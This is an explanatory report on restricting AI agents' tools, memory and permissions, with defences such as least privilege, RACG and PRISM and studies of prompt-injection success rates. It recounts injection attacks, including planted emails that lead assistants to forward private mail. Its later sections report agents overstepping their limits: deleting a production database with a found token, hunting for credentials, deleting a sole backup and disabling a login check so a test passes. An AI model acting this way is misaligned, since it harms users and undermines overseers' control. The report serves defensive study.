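# Limiting the tools, memory and permissions of AI systems, and what the limits cost

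## What does it mean to limit an AI system's tools, memory and permissions?

A language model on its own produces only text. It can search a mailbox, edit a file or pay an invoice only after a developer connects it to other software, and the developer decides how much access it has. The developer may leave out a tool, supply a login that opens a single folder, discard the record of past conversations, or run the system on a machine without internet access. Security engineers have restricted ordinary programs in similar ways for half a century. This is harder with AI systems because much of their usefulness depends on access that nobody can list in advance.

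### How a model becomes an agent

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A *tool* is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a web search, a command to the operating system or an email sender. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how a tool call works. The software surrounding the model shows it a list of tool definitions, and the model writes a structured request for one of them. The software, not the model, then runs the tool, and the result may shape what the model does next.

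Engineers call this cycle the agent loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes it for Codex, the company's coding agent. On each pass, the model either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the agent runs the tool, appends the output to the original prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user, which may be an answer or a further question.

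In this loop, the model works only from its *context*, the text it is given when it produces its next step. The context holds the user's request, the tool descriptions and every tool result so far. The software around the model is the *harness*. It assembles the context, exposes the tools, manages execution and carries state from one interaction to the next (Kundel, 2026, *Codex, Behind the Harness*). Most of the limits in use today are in the harness or in the accounts and machines that the tools reach. The model only proposes a call, so other software can refuse it.

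### The separate limits, and who sets them

People often speak of "giving an AI access" as if access were one dial. There are at least five.

The harness determines which tools the model has. *Permissions* determine what a call to one of those tools can access or change. For example, if two agents have the same file-opening tool, one running under an account limited to a single folder can open far fewer files than one running under an administrator's account.

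Developers and users also control what goes into the context, such as which documents to attach and how much of the earlier conversation to keep. *Memory* is information that the system keeps from one session and supplies to the model in a later one. With memory switched off, each session starts from what the user provides. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence assistants agents* warns that if an assistant is tricked or makes a mistake, malicious or sensitive content may stay in memory and affect future conversations.

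Finally, a *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and machines an agent can reach. It restricts the agent's surroundings but does not account for the user's purpose. Surapani and colleagues point out that a sandbox may stop a command that wipes a disk, but cannot determine whether the user's task justifies sending a particular email.

In this report, *scope* means the part of the world a user has authorised an agent to act on for a given task. It seldom matches the agent's permissions. A user who types "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, and no computer can check a tool call against that goal directly. The software usually checks a permission such as "may send email", which doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task the email is for.

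Several parties set these limits. A product's developer chooses its tools and writes the harness. The employer that deploys it, called the "operator" in the security literature, creates the agent's accounts and can forbid things that an individual user would allow. The user decides whether to connect a mailbox and what to ask for. Microsoft, which sells both agents and the identity software that controls their access, advises employers to define roles around small tasks, to separate reading from writing, and to restrict each role by resource, data and operation. It also describes how permissions become too broad over time. A team gives an agent a broad reading role because that is quick. When the workflow grows to include fixing what the agent finds, the team grants wider access than it intended and moves on.

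### An email assistant at three levels of access

An assistant for email makes these distinctions concrete.

The *paste-only* assistant has no tools. The user copies a message into a chat window and gets back a summary or a draft reply. The assistant has no access to the rest of the correspondence, and the user has to find the messages, copy them and send the replies.

The *read-only* assistant can search the user's mailbox and open messages. It can find last spring's dispute over an invoice by itself and summarise forty messages about it. Its context now includes private correspondence that the user did not select and text from anyone who has the user's address.

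The *full-access* assistant can read, send and delete, and its memory is on. It can answer routine meeting requests, clear out newsletters and remember that the user prefers short replies. It is the only one of the three that can finish a job without the user's help, but it is also the only one that can delete a contract.

The best-known way for such an assistant to go wrong is *prompt injection*, in which content an agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to make it serve someone other than its user. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, an open-source community that ranks security risks, gives an example. A developer wants an app that summarises incoming mail and picks a plugin that can also send mail. An attacker's email then tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP attributes this to excessive functionality,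 permissions and autonomy. The developer could limit functionality by using a plugin that only reads mail, permissions by logging in to the mail service with read-only rights, or autonomy by requiring the user to review each draft and press "send".

Any one of those remedies would interrupt this attack, but they have different drawbacks. A read-only login prevents the assistant from ever sending anything. If review is mandatory instead, the assistant can still prepare every message, but reviewing them takes the user's attention.

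This can happen without an attacker. OWASP counts ordinary model errors among the triggers, and an agent may also take an *overeager action*, a step that helps with a legitimate task but goes beyond what the user authorised. If asked to tidy the inbox, the full-access assistant might also empty the archive. Practitioners have grown more concerned about excessive agency, which moved from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the ranking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP (2026), the announcement of that edition, Steve Wilson, who founded the list and works for a security company, concludes that designers should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

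### Least privilege

The standard rule for choosing among such setups is *least privilege*, which is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed it sixth among eight design principles for protecting data on shared machines. Under this rule, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced the page with this principle for a university course in computer security.

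Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason for the principle of least privilege was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors, a concern they put before attackers. It also reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, so improper uses become less likely and an auditor who suspects misuse has fewer programs to examine. A companion principle says that systems should deny access by default and grant it explicitly. A mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly. When a system instead allows everything except what is explicitly forbidden, a mistake allows access that should have been denied and may go unnoticed in normal use.

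For agents, it is hard to know in advance which privileges are "necessary to complete the job". Someone can list the files a payroll program needs before it runs. But someone who asks an assistant to find out why a client is unhappy cannot say beforehand whether the answer is in an old thread, a calendar entry or a shared contract, so the minimum set of privileges becomes clear only after the work is done. Surapani and colleagues write that agents are valuable because they execute flexibly, and that this tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. They conclude that least privilege is both more important for agents and harder to achieve.

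### The confused deputy

A second idea from older computing explains how a program can do damage even when every permission check passes. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so engineers gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

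The code that wrote the output had been correct when it was written, so Hardy could not blame it. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, the user gives it one for the debugging file, and the compiler has none for the billing file.

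The full-access email assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the right to send mail from the user's account, and it reads messages from strangers who don't have that right. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that this problem is worse than the classical confused deputy, which engineers can repair. He calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it treats everything in its prompt as one run of text from which to predict the next token, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between instructions and data. He expects designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks but never to eliminate the vulnerability. He also passes on the rule that a model processing someone's content should have no more privileges than that person. Applied strictly,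 this rule forbids the full-access assistant, since it processes email from strangers.

Surapani and colleagues are more optimistic about capabilities. They argue that a system built on capabilities throughout has no stray authority for untrusted text to exploit, so the confused deputy problem cannot arise, although none of the frameworks they reviewed enforces this from end to end. They disagree with David C less than it seems, because David C's claim is that the model can be confused whatever surrounds it, while theirs is about what a confused model can access. The protection therefore depends heavily on how narrow the capability is. They concede that a capability for a whole email service still grants too much, since a tricked assistant could use it to write to anyone. A capability that covered only replies within a single thread would leave an attacker outside that thread with little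 to gain.

### Where authority can narrow

Limiting an agent requires deciding where the limit applies. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which designers can apply least privilege. The last involves *sub-agents*, helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task.

| Level | What becomes narrower | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The tools the model sees | Search and read tools, but no delete tool |
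| Single call | Whether the current step needs the tool | The send tool stays closed while the assistant is still gathering messages |
| Arguments | The recipient, file path, query or amount | Replies go only to people already on the thread |
| Data returned | How much of a result reaches the model | Messages arrive with account numbers blacked out |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that writes summaries cannot send mail |

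Strict limits at one level do not make up for weak limits at another. A short tool list helps little if each tool on it is broadly powerful, which the review identifies as a recurring weakness. Limits can also be lost, less visibly, when one agent delegates to another. In the review's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, one message contains a planted request for a payment, and the main agent passes that request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment, because it can check who is calling but not whether a stranger's email prompted the call.

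Permissions that are harmless separately can cause problems when combined. For example, an assistant with access to a user's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer relationships that no single source discloses. Permissions can also become outdated during a task. A tool call that was proper at the first step may be improper at the fiftieth if the user has changed the instructions or the task is already complete.

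### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue for restricting AI systems often conflate the claims that limits prevent harm, that they improve focus and that they are worth their drawbacks, though each can be true without the others.

Researchers can study whether limits prevent harm by attacking agents and measuring the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted, or by counting overeager actions in ordinary work. Whether a limit works depends on the harm. Read-only access stops the email assistant from deleting a contract but not from summarising it wrongly. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege only as a way to limit damage, and did not claim that a restricted program does its job better.

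The claim about focus is that a model works more accurately with fewer tools or less text in its context. If so, a limit can only improve focus by changing the context, and many safety limits don't change it. Removing twenty tool descriptions shortens what the model reads at every step, but making the mailbox login read-only changes nothing the model can see until a call fails. A company can therefore make its assistant safer without making it more focused, or trim the context to get better answers without reducing the permissions of the account the tools use.

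Judging the drawbacks of a restriction requires comparison, and few measurements are available. Surapani and colleagues want evaluators to report false denials (refusals of legitimate actions), the burden on users and the delay, alongside the rate at which a mechanism prevents attacks. They find no agreed criteria for doing so. Some drawbacks are easy to overlook because they fall on people. A *permission prompt* is a request that a person approve one action before the agent carries it out. It preserves the assistant's abilities but takes up the user's attention, and after many such requests users may develop *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving without reading. Restrictions can also distort what people believe about AI systems. Someone who has only used the paste-only assistant has never seen an AI system search a mailbox, and may blame the technology for a limitation that comes from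 the setup.

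## How does withholding a tool or permission prevent harm?

The email assistant with full access can do damage if a stranger's message tricks it or if it makes a mistake on its own. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, distinguishes the same two dangers in coding agents and worries more about attackers.

Withholding a tool or permission can stop an attacker from using it and limit the damage from the model's own mistakes. An attacker who takes control of an assistant with no send tool cannot make it send anything. If the assistant's login can delete only newsletters, a mistaken deletion can remove nothing else. The model is still as easy to fool and as likely to err, so the whole benefit comes from restricting what it can do.

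### Removing the tool an attacker needs

A prompt injection succeeds only if its text gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions and the model has a tool that can carry them out. Most defences target the text, for example by scanning it for suspicious instructions or cleaning it before the model reads it. Withholding the tool prevents the attack from succeeding even when those defences fail.

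*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) considers an email summariser much like the one in OWASP's example. If the summariser can also send, forward or delete email when it reads an attacker's message, the user is protected only if the model refuses to follow the attacker's instructions. Without those tools, the summariser cannot take any of these actions, however the attack is worded.

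Withholding a tool works only if the harness rejects calls to tools it has not listed. Deleting a tool's description from the context but leaving the function connected only hides the tool, and a model might still call it by name. Iyer and Suresh Babu therefore assume that the software treats the visible list as the complete set of callable tools. Many coding agents also have a shell, a tool that runs any command on the machine, including commands that delete files or contact web services. Removing a "delete file" tool from an agent with an unrestricted shell does almost nothing to prevent it from deleting files.

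Many tasks need a risky tool at some point, so some designs supply it only for the step that uses it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a pattern called plan-then-execute. A planner model writes the full list of steps before the agent reads any outside content. A separate executor carries out the steps, and the harness gives it only the tool for the current one. If the plan is to work out a total cost and then email the result, the executor has a calculator but no email tool during the calculation, so an instruction to send mail that arrives at that point has no effect.

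Limiting which actions an agent takes doesn't control the content of those actions, so harmful content can still pass through a permitted step. In another of their examples, the plan is to find a company's latest report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can put a phishing message in the report, and the agent will deliver it while following its plan exactly.

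Developers can also withhold data. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting a personal assistant in two. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services. For each task, it starts a short-lived agent that receives only the details the task needs and ends when the task does. In the paper's example, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns an instruction to authorise a $500 payment. An agent that is only comparing flights doesn't need the user's card number, and without it the instruction is much harder to carry out.

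### A credential wider than the task

A narrow permission can also limit the harm from a mistake that involves no attacker. In April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also had access to the live production database that customers depended on, and deleted it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

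The fullest technical account comes from Railway, which hosted the database and has its own reputation to protect. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token, a string that software uses in place of a password, on the user's machine. The agent used it to send Railway a request to delete the storage volume, and Railway's system carried out the request, as it would have for a deployment script. Nobody had asked for a deletion, but Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided it was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

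A Railway token can cover a customer's whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and the customer can restrict a project token to one environment, such as staging. The token on this machine covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice clear and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

If the token had been restricted to staging, the agent could have made the same misjudgement and deleted only test data. That would have inconvenienced a few developers instead of causing a 30-hour outage for paying customers.

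The case also shows how easily people underestimate an agent's permissions. The agent sent its request with an ordinary command, so removing a "delete database" tool would not have helped. In practice, the agent had the permissions of every credential it could find on the machine.

The harm also depended on how quickly the deletion took effect. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion request sent by software took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and, Tom's Hardware reports, extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software. This delay lets an agent keep its permissions while giving people time to undo a mistaken deletion.

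Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connector for agents, which uses short-lived tokens, covers only the projects a user selects and offers a fixed set of tools. His claim that an agent using it cannot "go rogue" is too strong. An agent with a shell can bypass the connector if an old account-wide token is still on the same machine, much as the agent at PocketOS bypassed the safeguards on Railway's website.

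### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

An assistant that must sometimes send mail cannot finish its job without the send tool, but if the tool is always available, an attacker can use it at any time. Iyer and Suresh Babu propose Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), which hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trustworthy source has authorised its use.

RACG starts from a description of each tool, which developers write in advance. The description records what must be true before the tool can run, what becomes true afterwards, and the tool's cost, risk level and authorization condition. Tools that only read are low risk. Tools that make reversible changes, such as moving a file, are medium risk. Tools that send, delete, share or pay are high risk. The authorization condition for a send tool might be that the recipient is confirmed.

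At each step the software looks for a sequence of tool calls that leads from the current situation to the user's goal. It gives every candidate path a score and prefers the lowest:

*score = total cost of the steps + λ × total risk of the steps*

In the experiments, each step counts as 1 unit of work. Low risk counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 4. The operator chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much extra work is acceptable to avoid risk. Suppose that either one high-risk step or three read-only steps would reach the goal.

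| λ | One high-risk step | Three read-only steps | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0 × 4 = 1 | 3 | High-risk |
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 2 | 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 | 3 | Read-only |

The two paths score equally at λ = 0.5, which is the safe path's two extra steps divided by the risk value of 4. Above that, the software picks the safe path. At λ = 2, the default in the experiments, it would accept a safe path up to seven steps longer than a single risky call.

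The software then applies the gate to the next tool on the chosen path. If the tool is low risk or its authorization condition is already met, the software shows it to the model. Otherwise, the software hides that tool and shows the least risky one that could satisfy the condition, such as a tool that asks the user to confirm a recipient. If no trusted tool can satisfy the condition, the software stops and requests outside help.

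In Iyer and Suresh Babu's example, a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent searches for the message, reads it and writes a draft. It gets the send tool only once the recipient is confirmed. If the user had asked for a summary instead, no path to the goal would include sending an email, so the agent would never get the tool.

Setting λ, the penalty for risk, too low made the agent less useful but no less safe. The gate hid unauthorised tools at every value of λ that Iyer and Suresh Babu tried. At λ = 0.5, however, the software kept choosing short, risky paths that the gate then blocked. Half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed, and overall completion fell from 100% to 89%. From λ = 1 upwards, the agent took the longer route and finished every task.

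They tested the method on 182 tasks with 100 simulated tools, first using a scripted agent that obeyed any injected instruction if it could see the tool the instruction required. Every attack succeeded when all tools were visible. With a filter that showed tools based only on need, not risk, 25% succeeded, and with RACG none did. Seven commercial and open models were then tested with 240 attacks on each setup, and the success rates were again 25% with the need-only filter and 0% with RACG. The models also completed every task that needed authorization, while RACG increased the text they processed by about 17%.

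The experiment confirms that the software works as designed, but it is weak evidence of how often a real attack would succeed. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that they wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and they have not yet run the method on an independent benchmark. The 25% is the share of attacked tasks, 20 out of 80, in which they had placed a dangerous shortcut. The zero follows from the design, since no model can call a tool that the software withholds.

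RACG does not stop an attacker from misusing a tool after legitimate authorisation. It also does not stop an agent from calling a tool with the wrong arguments, so a tricked agent might send an authorised email with false content or to the wrong address. If a developer labels a dangerous tool as low risk, the gate lets it through. Labelling takes judgement. For example, the two people who labelled the tools disagreed about updating a calendar event, which could move a legal deadline. They settled disputes by choosing the higher risk level.

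The greatest weakness is the authorization condition. When Iyer and Suresh Babu let injected text mark a condition as met, attack success rose back to 25%. In their benchmark, reading an email authorizes both replying to it and deleting it. They specify that the authorization must come from verified metadata or a user action, never from the text of the message. If a developer ignored this requirement, replying and deleting would become available just as the model read the attacker's text.

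### Rules about combinations

RACG labels tools one at a time, and Iyer and Suresh Babu concede that tools which are harmless alone may be dangerous in sequence. Two rules of thumb from 2025 address combinations. One is Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make an agent collect the private data and send it away. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

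The trifecta leaves out attacks that don't need the agent to send out data, such as deleting files. According to *Agents Rule of Two*, a set of notes by Samsen Knowledge, Meta extended Willison's idea to cover these attacks by adding changes of state, such as modifying a file or buying something.

The result is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

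- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person must approve what the agent does.

Meta's own example is an email assistant that reads new messages from various senders, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. Like the full-access assistant, it has all three properties. A developer could make it comply with the rule by removing the send tool, which gives the read-only assistant. This works only if the assistant has no other way to send data out, such as opening a web address. The developer could instead let it read only mail from trusted senders. It could then search the mailbox and reply without approval, but it couldn't handle enquiries from new customers.

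The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to predict how well a model resists attack. It is also coarse, since an assistant that can reply only within an existing thread counts as communicating externally, the same as one that can write to anyone. The rule applies to a single session, so it does not by itself protect against planted text that an agent stores in memory and reads in a later session.

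Meta's diagram labels any combination of two properties "safe". Such a combination is safe at most from prompt injection, the danger the rule addresses. The agent at PocketOS could access a sensitive system and change its state, which was enough for it to delete a production database without any hostile input. A team that follows the Rule of Two still needs narrow credentials and a way to undo mistakes.

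### How much work restricted agents still complete

Figures on attacks are of little use without the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still finishes. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a system that chooses an agent's tools before a session begins.

PRISM tests whether a task needs a tool by running the task in a sandbox with the tool, then resetting the environment and running it again without the tool. The tool's necessity is the probability of success with it minus the probability without it. There are too many combinations of 160 tools to test them all, so Luo and colleagues used 512 sandbox runs on each benchmark to train a model to predict success for untried combinations.

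One example is an operations assistant with 47 tools, 21 of them high risk. It often had to find out from the logs why a software release had failed and then file a bug report. Its success rate on this job fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files, and to 8% without the tool for creating a report. The agent had used the shell to search the logs in 31% of unrestricted runs, but removing it made no measurable difference because the agent read copies of the logs through another tool. An administrator who granted permissions based on past use would have kept the shell, the most powerful of the three tools, even though the job did not need it.

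PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a small set of tools. On average, it produced about seven roles with 9.9 tools each, 78.3% fewer than the 45.7 tools available under full access. When PRISM cannot determine which of two roles a new task belongs to, it grants only the tools they share and asks the user about the rest, which happened in 6.8% of sessions.

Luo and colleagues also measured the "blast radius", the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker can reach after compromising one tool. They mapped which tools' outputs could feed into others and assumed that the attacker would pick the best starting point. When they selected tools without accounting for the attacker's choice, the blast radius rose from 15.9% to 27.3% while task completion barely changed. The number of tools is therefore a poor measure of exposure, because exposure also depends on how the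 tools can be combined, which is why the combination rules exist.

They also ran two defences from 2025 for comparison. Progent enforces written rules about which tool calls are allowed. CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the data it reads and limits what untrusted data can trigger. The last column of the table comes from 486 injection attempts in AgentDojo, a public benchmark. The other columns cover 325 tasks from AgentDojo and two other benchmarks.

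| Setup | Tasks completed | Reduction in usable tools | Blast radius | Injections that led to a high-risk action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 0% | 100% | 58.2% |
| CaMeL | 77.1% | 66.5% | 36.5% | Not reported |
| Progent | 76.3% | 69.4% | 33.8% | 20.5% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 6.1% |

PRISM completed 1.2 percentage points fewer tasks, which was not a statistically significant drop, and even Progent lost only about three points. On these benchmarks, most of the authority that agents held by default was not needed for the tasks. The injections that still succeeded against PRISM were mostly in tasks that required permission to make changes, and RACG has the same gap. Withholding works best on tools that the task doesn't need, and does little to stop an attacker from misusing the others.

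The comparison between systems is weaker than the comparison with full access, because Luo and colleagues designed PRISM and also wrote the rules that Progent enforced in their tests. Another team might have got better results from Progent. All the figures are averages over four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 58.2% for unrestricted agents describes an earlier generation. The simulated environments were also more predictable than real ones. Luo and colleagues warn that PRISM's judgements about which tools are unnecessary may prove optimistic in practice, and that success would fall if users brought new kinds of task.

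### Can newer models resist injection unaided?

Meta proposed the Rule of Two as a temporary measure until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If the latest models already refuse almost every attack, there is less reason to accept an assistant that cannot send email.

The best evidence for this view is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test it in July 2026 alongside OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. The attacks hid instructions in content that the agent read, and a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

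With permission prompts off and no additional safeguards, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models. If that average covers the three models Anthropic names, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded, or 137 of 720. Both companies also offer a mode in which software reviews the agent's actions. In those modes, no attack succeeded against Claude and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

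One company's models resisted nearly every attack in this test, while a strong competitor failed against about one in five. If an employer removed restrictions because "newer models resist injection", its protection would depend heavily on which model its staff used.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than on the models under test, as a determined attacker would. The figures for both companies may therefore understate the risk from someone who can keep trying against the current model. The choice of an older Claude model may also make the result more impressive, since attacks that work on one Claude model might be expected to work on its successors. The test used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in the two companies' own browser products, and OpenAI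 updated its review mode shortly before Anthropic published.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues got very different results in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (March 2026). They connected agents to 122 real tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email and files. They generated 100 legitimate requests and 50 malicious ones, each disguised with a plausible reason, and ran 500 attacks on each model in each of two modes. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that chose their next action one step at a time, and 79.05% of the time against agents that first wrote a plan.

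The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3 with no added defences. It included no Claude model, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's figure. It also counted milder harms, such as marking unfinished tasks wrongly, whereas Trajectory Labs counted only irreversible ones. Some of the drop from 90.2% for GPT-5 in the step-by-step mode to 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol may be progress between the two models, but the attacks, the tools and the definition of success also changed, so the drop does not measure that progress.

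The result for planning agents seems to conflict with Del Rosario and colleagues' argument that a plan written in advance prevents injected text from adding new actions. Planning lowered the average for three of the four models and slightly raised it for DeepSeek-v3. Enforcement probably explains the discrepancy. A plan limits an agent when the harness blocks any call outside it, but Zhang and colleagues describe the plan as guidance for the model and tested no mechanism that restricted the agent to it.

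Attacks can also be part of the task itself. Vaughan (2026) describes IssueTrojanBench, a test published in July 2026 that used malicious issue reports, which are written requests telling a programmer what to fix. Across 4,176 runs on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, 66.5% of the malicious requests got past every safeguard. One type of attack tells the agent to install a harmful software package disguised as one the project needs. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in web pages may still follow this one, because its job is to carry out the issue. According to Vaughan, the main protection in these products was the model's refusal, not the software around it.

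Independent researchers have also tested Anthropic's published claims. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Opus 5 that Rehberger claims works 80% of the time with Anthropic's review mode switched on. This does not contradict the Trajectory Labs figures, which describe a fixed set of 72 scenarios, but it shows that a low average gives users little protection from an attacker who finds a reusable method outside that set. Withholding a tool or narrowing a credential still limits the damage in that case, whichever model is running and however the attacker manipulated it.

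## Do AI agents stay within limits they are only told about?

A user who wants the full-access email assistant to keep every message can write "don't delete anything" in the request or connect the assistant through a login that lacks permission to delete. The instruction is a *stated limit*, which the model reads along with the rest of its context. The restricted login is an *enforced limit*, because the mail service rejects any attempt to delete a message, whatever the model writes.

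Stated limits take one sentence to write, and they can express things that no permission system can check, such as "only delete what is obviously rubbish". They are also needed because an agent's permissions usually allow more than the user intends. To prevent those extra actions, the user depends on the model to follow instructions, or to guess correctly what the user would have said.

Attack success rates do not measure how well telling an agent its limits works when nobody is trying to mislead it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control dealt with agents that take unrequested actions on harmless tasks. The evidence on ordinary use comes from a handful of studies published in 2026, mostly on coding agents.

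### Overeager actions in ordinary work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from its internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository), listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit a login error during a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A third, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

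Anthropic distinguishes these overeager actions from honest mistakes (such as assuming a shared resource is private), from prompt injection, and from a model pursuing a goal of its own. The company says it does not currently see that last case in practice. Overeagerness is hard to tell from a mistake. The agent that targeted the wrong job may have been careless about permission or wrong about whose job it was.

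Anthropic published these examples to introduce a feature that blocks such actions, and it doesn't say how often they happen. The examples do show how ordinary the requests were. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 and Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026 describe more serious cases, in which agents being tested reached other organisations' systems without permission.

### Removing the sentence that sets the scope

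*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers count an action as overeager if the request did not authorise it, even by implication, and it either changed something on the machine or read a file they had marked as sensitive. A plan that the agent never carries out does not count.

In one scenario from Qu and colleagues, an agent must tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like an old backup but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live database. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. In the runs the paper uses as an illustration, three of four products deleted the backup. A benchmark that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have given those runs full marks.

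Other cases are harder to spot because the result looks like good work. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to make a failing test pass, and it rewrote the program's login check so that it no longer checked anyone. When asked to deploy a service to a test environment, Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a model from another company, searched the user's command history for a database password and used it.

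The full benchmark has 500 scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach. The researchers tested each scenario with scripted agents that behaved cautiously, moderately or recklessly, and kept it only if the cautious agent set off fewer traps than the reckless one. They then ran six models about 7,500 times in total, using four products: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands. Software logged the agents' commands, compared the files before and after each run, and applied fixed rules to decide whether the agent had overreached.

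While building the benchmark, Qu and colleagues noticed how much the results depended on the prompt. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions and ran both in Claude Code. The versions were identical except that one included text declaring what the user had consented to.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager runs, scope stated | Overeager runs, scope removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
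| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Removing the declaration raised the count from 0 of the 76 scenarios to 13 with GLM-4.6, and from 3 to 12 with Anthropic's own model.

The folder, files and task were the same in both versions, so removing the declaration left in place every clue that an attentive colleague would use to guess the boundary. The agents seem to have relied largely on the declaration, since without it they more often treated whatever served the goal as allowed. Qu and colleagues describe the behaviour with the declaration present as pattern-matching rather than inferring a boundary. That goes a little beyond the experiment, which shows that the declaration changes what agents do but doesn't show how they process it. A human contractor would also be more careful with a written list.

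Whatever the mechanism, the result is a reason to write down the agent's scope. It also means that a safety test that spells out the scope in every prompt will make the agent look more careful than it is with ordinary users, who rarely list what is off limits.

The size of the effect is unsettled. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and they say the result is an upper bound for cases sensitive to the wording. In the 500-scenario set, they varied five features at once, including the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files. GLM-4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 14.4% of those runs with no stated boundary and 11.8% with an explicit one, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When they repeated the short-prompt test for MiniMax-M2.7 with a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

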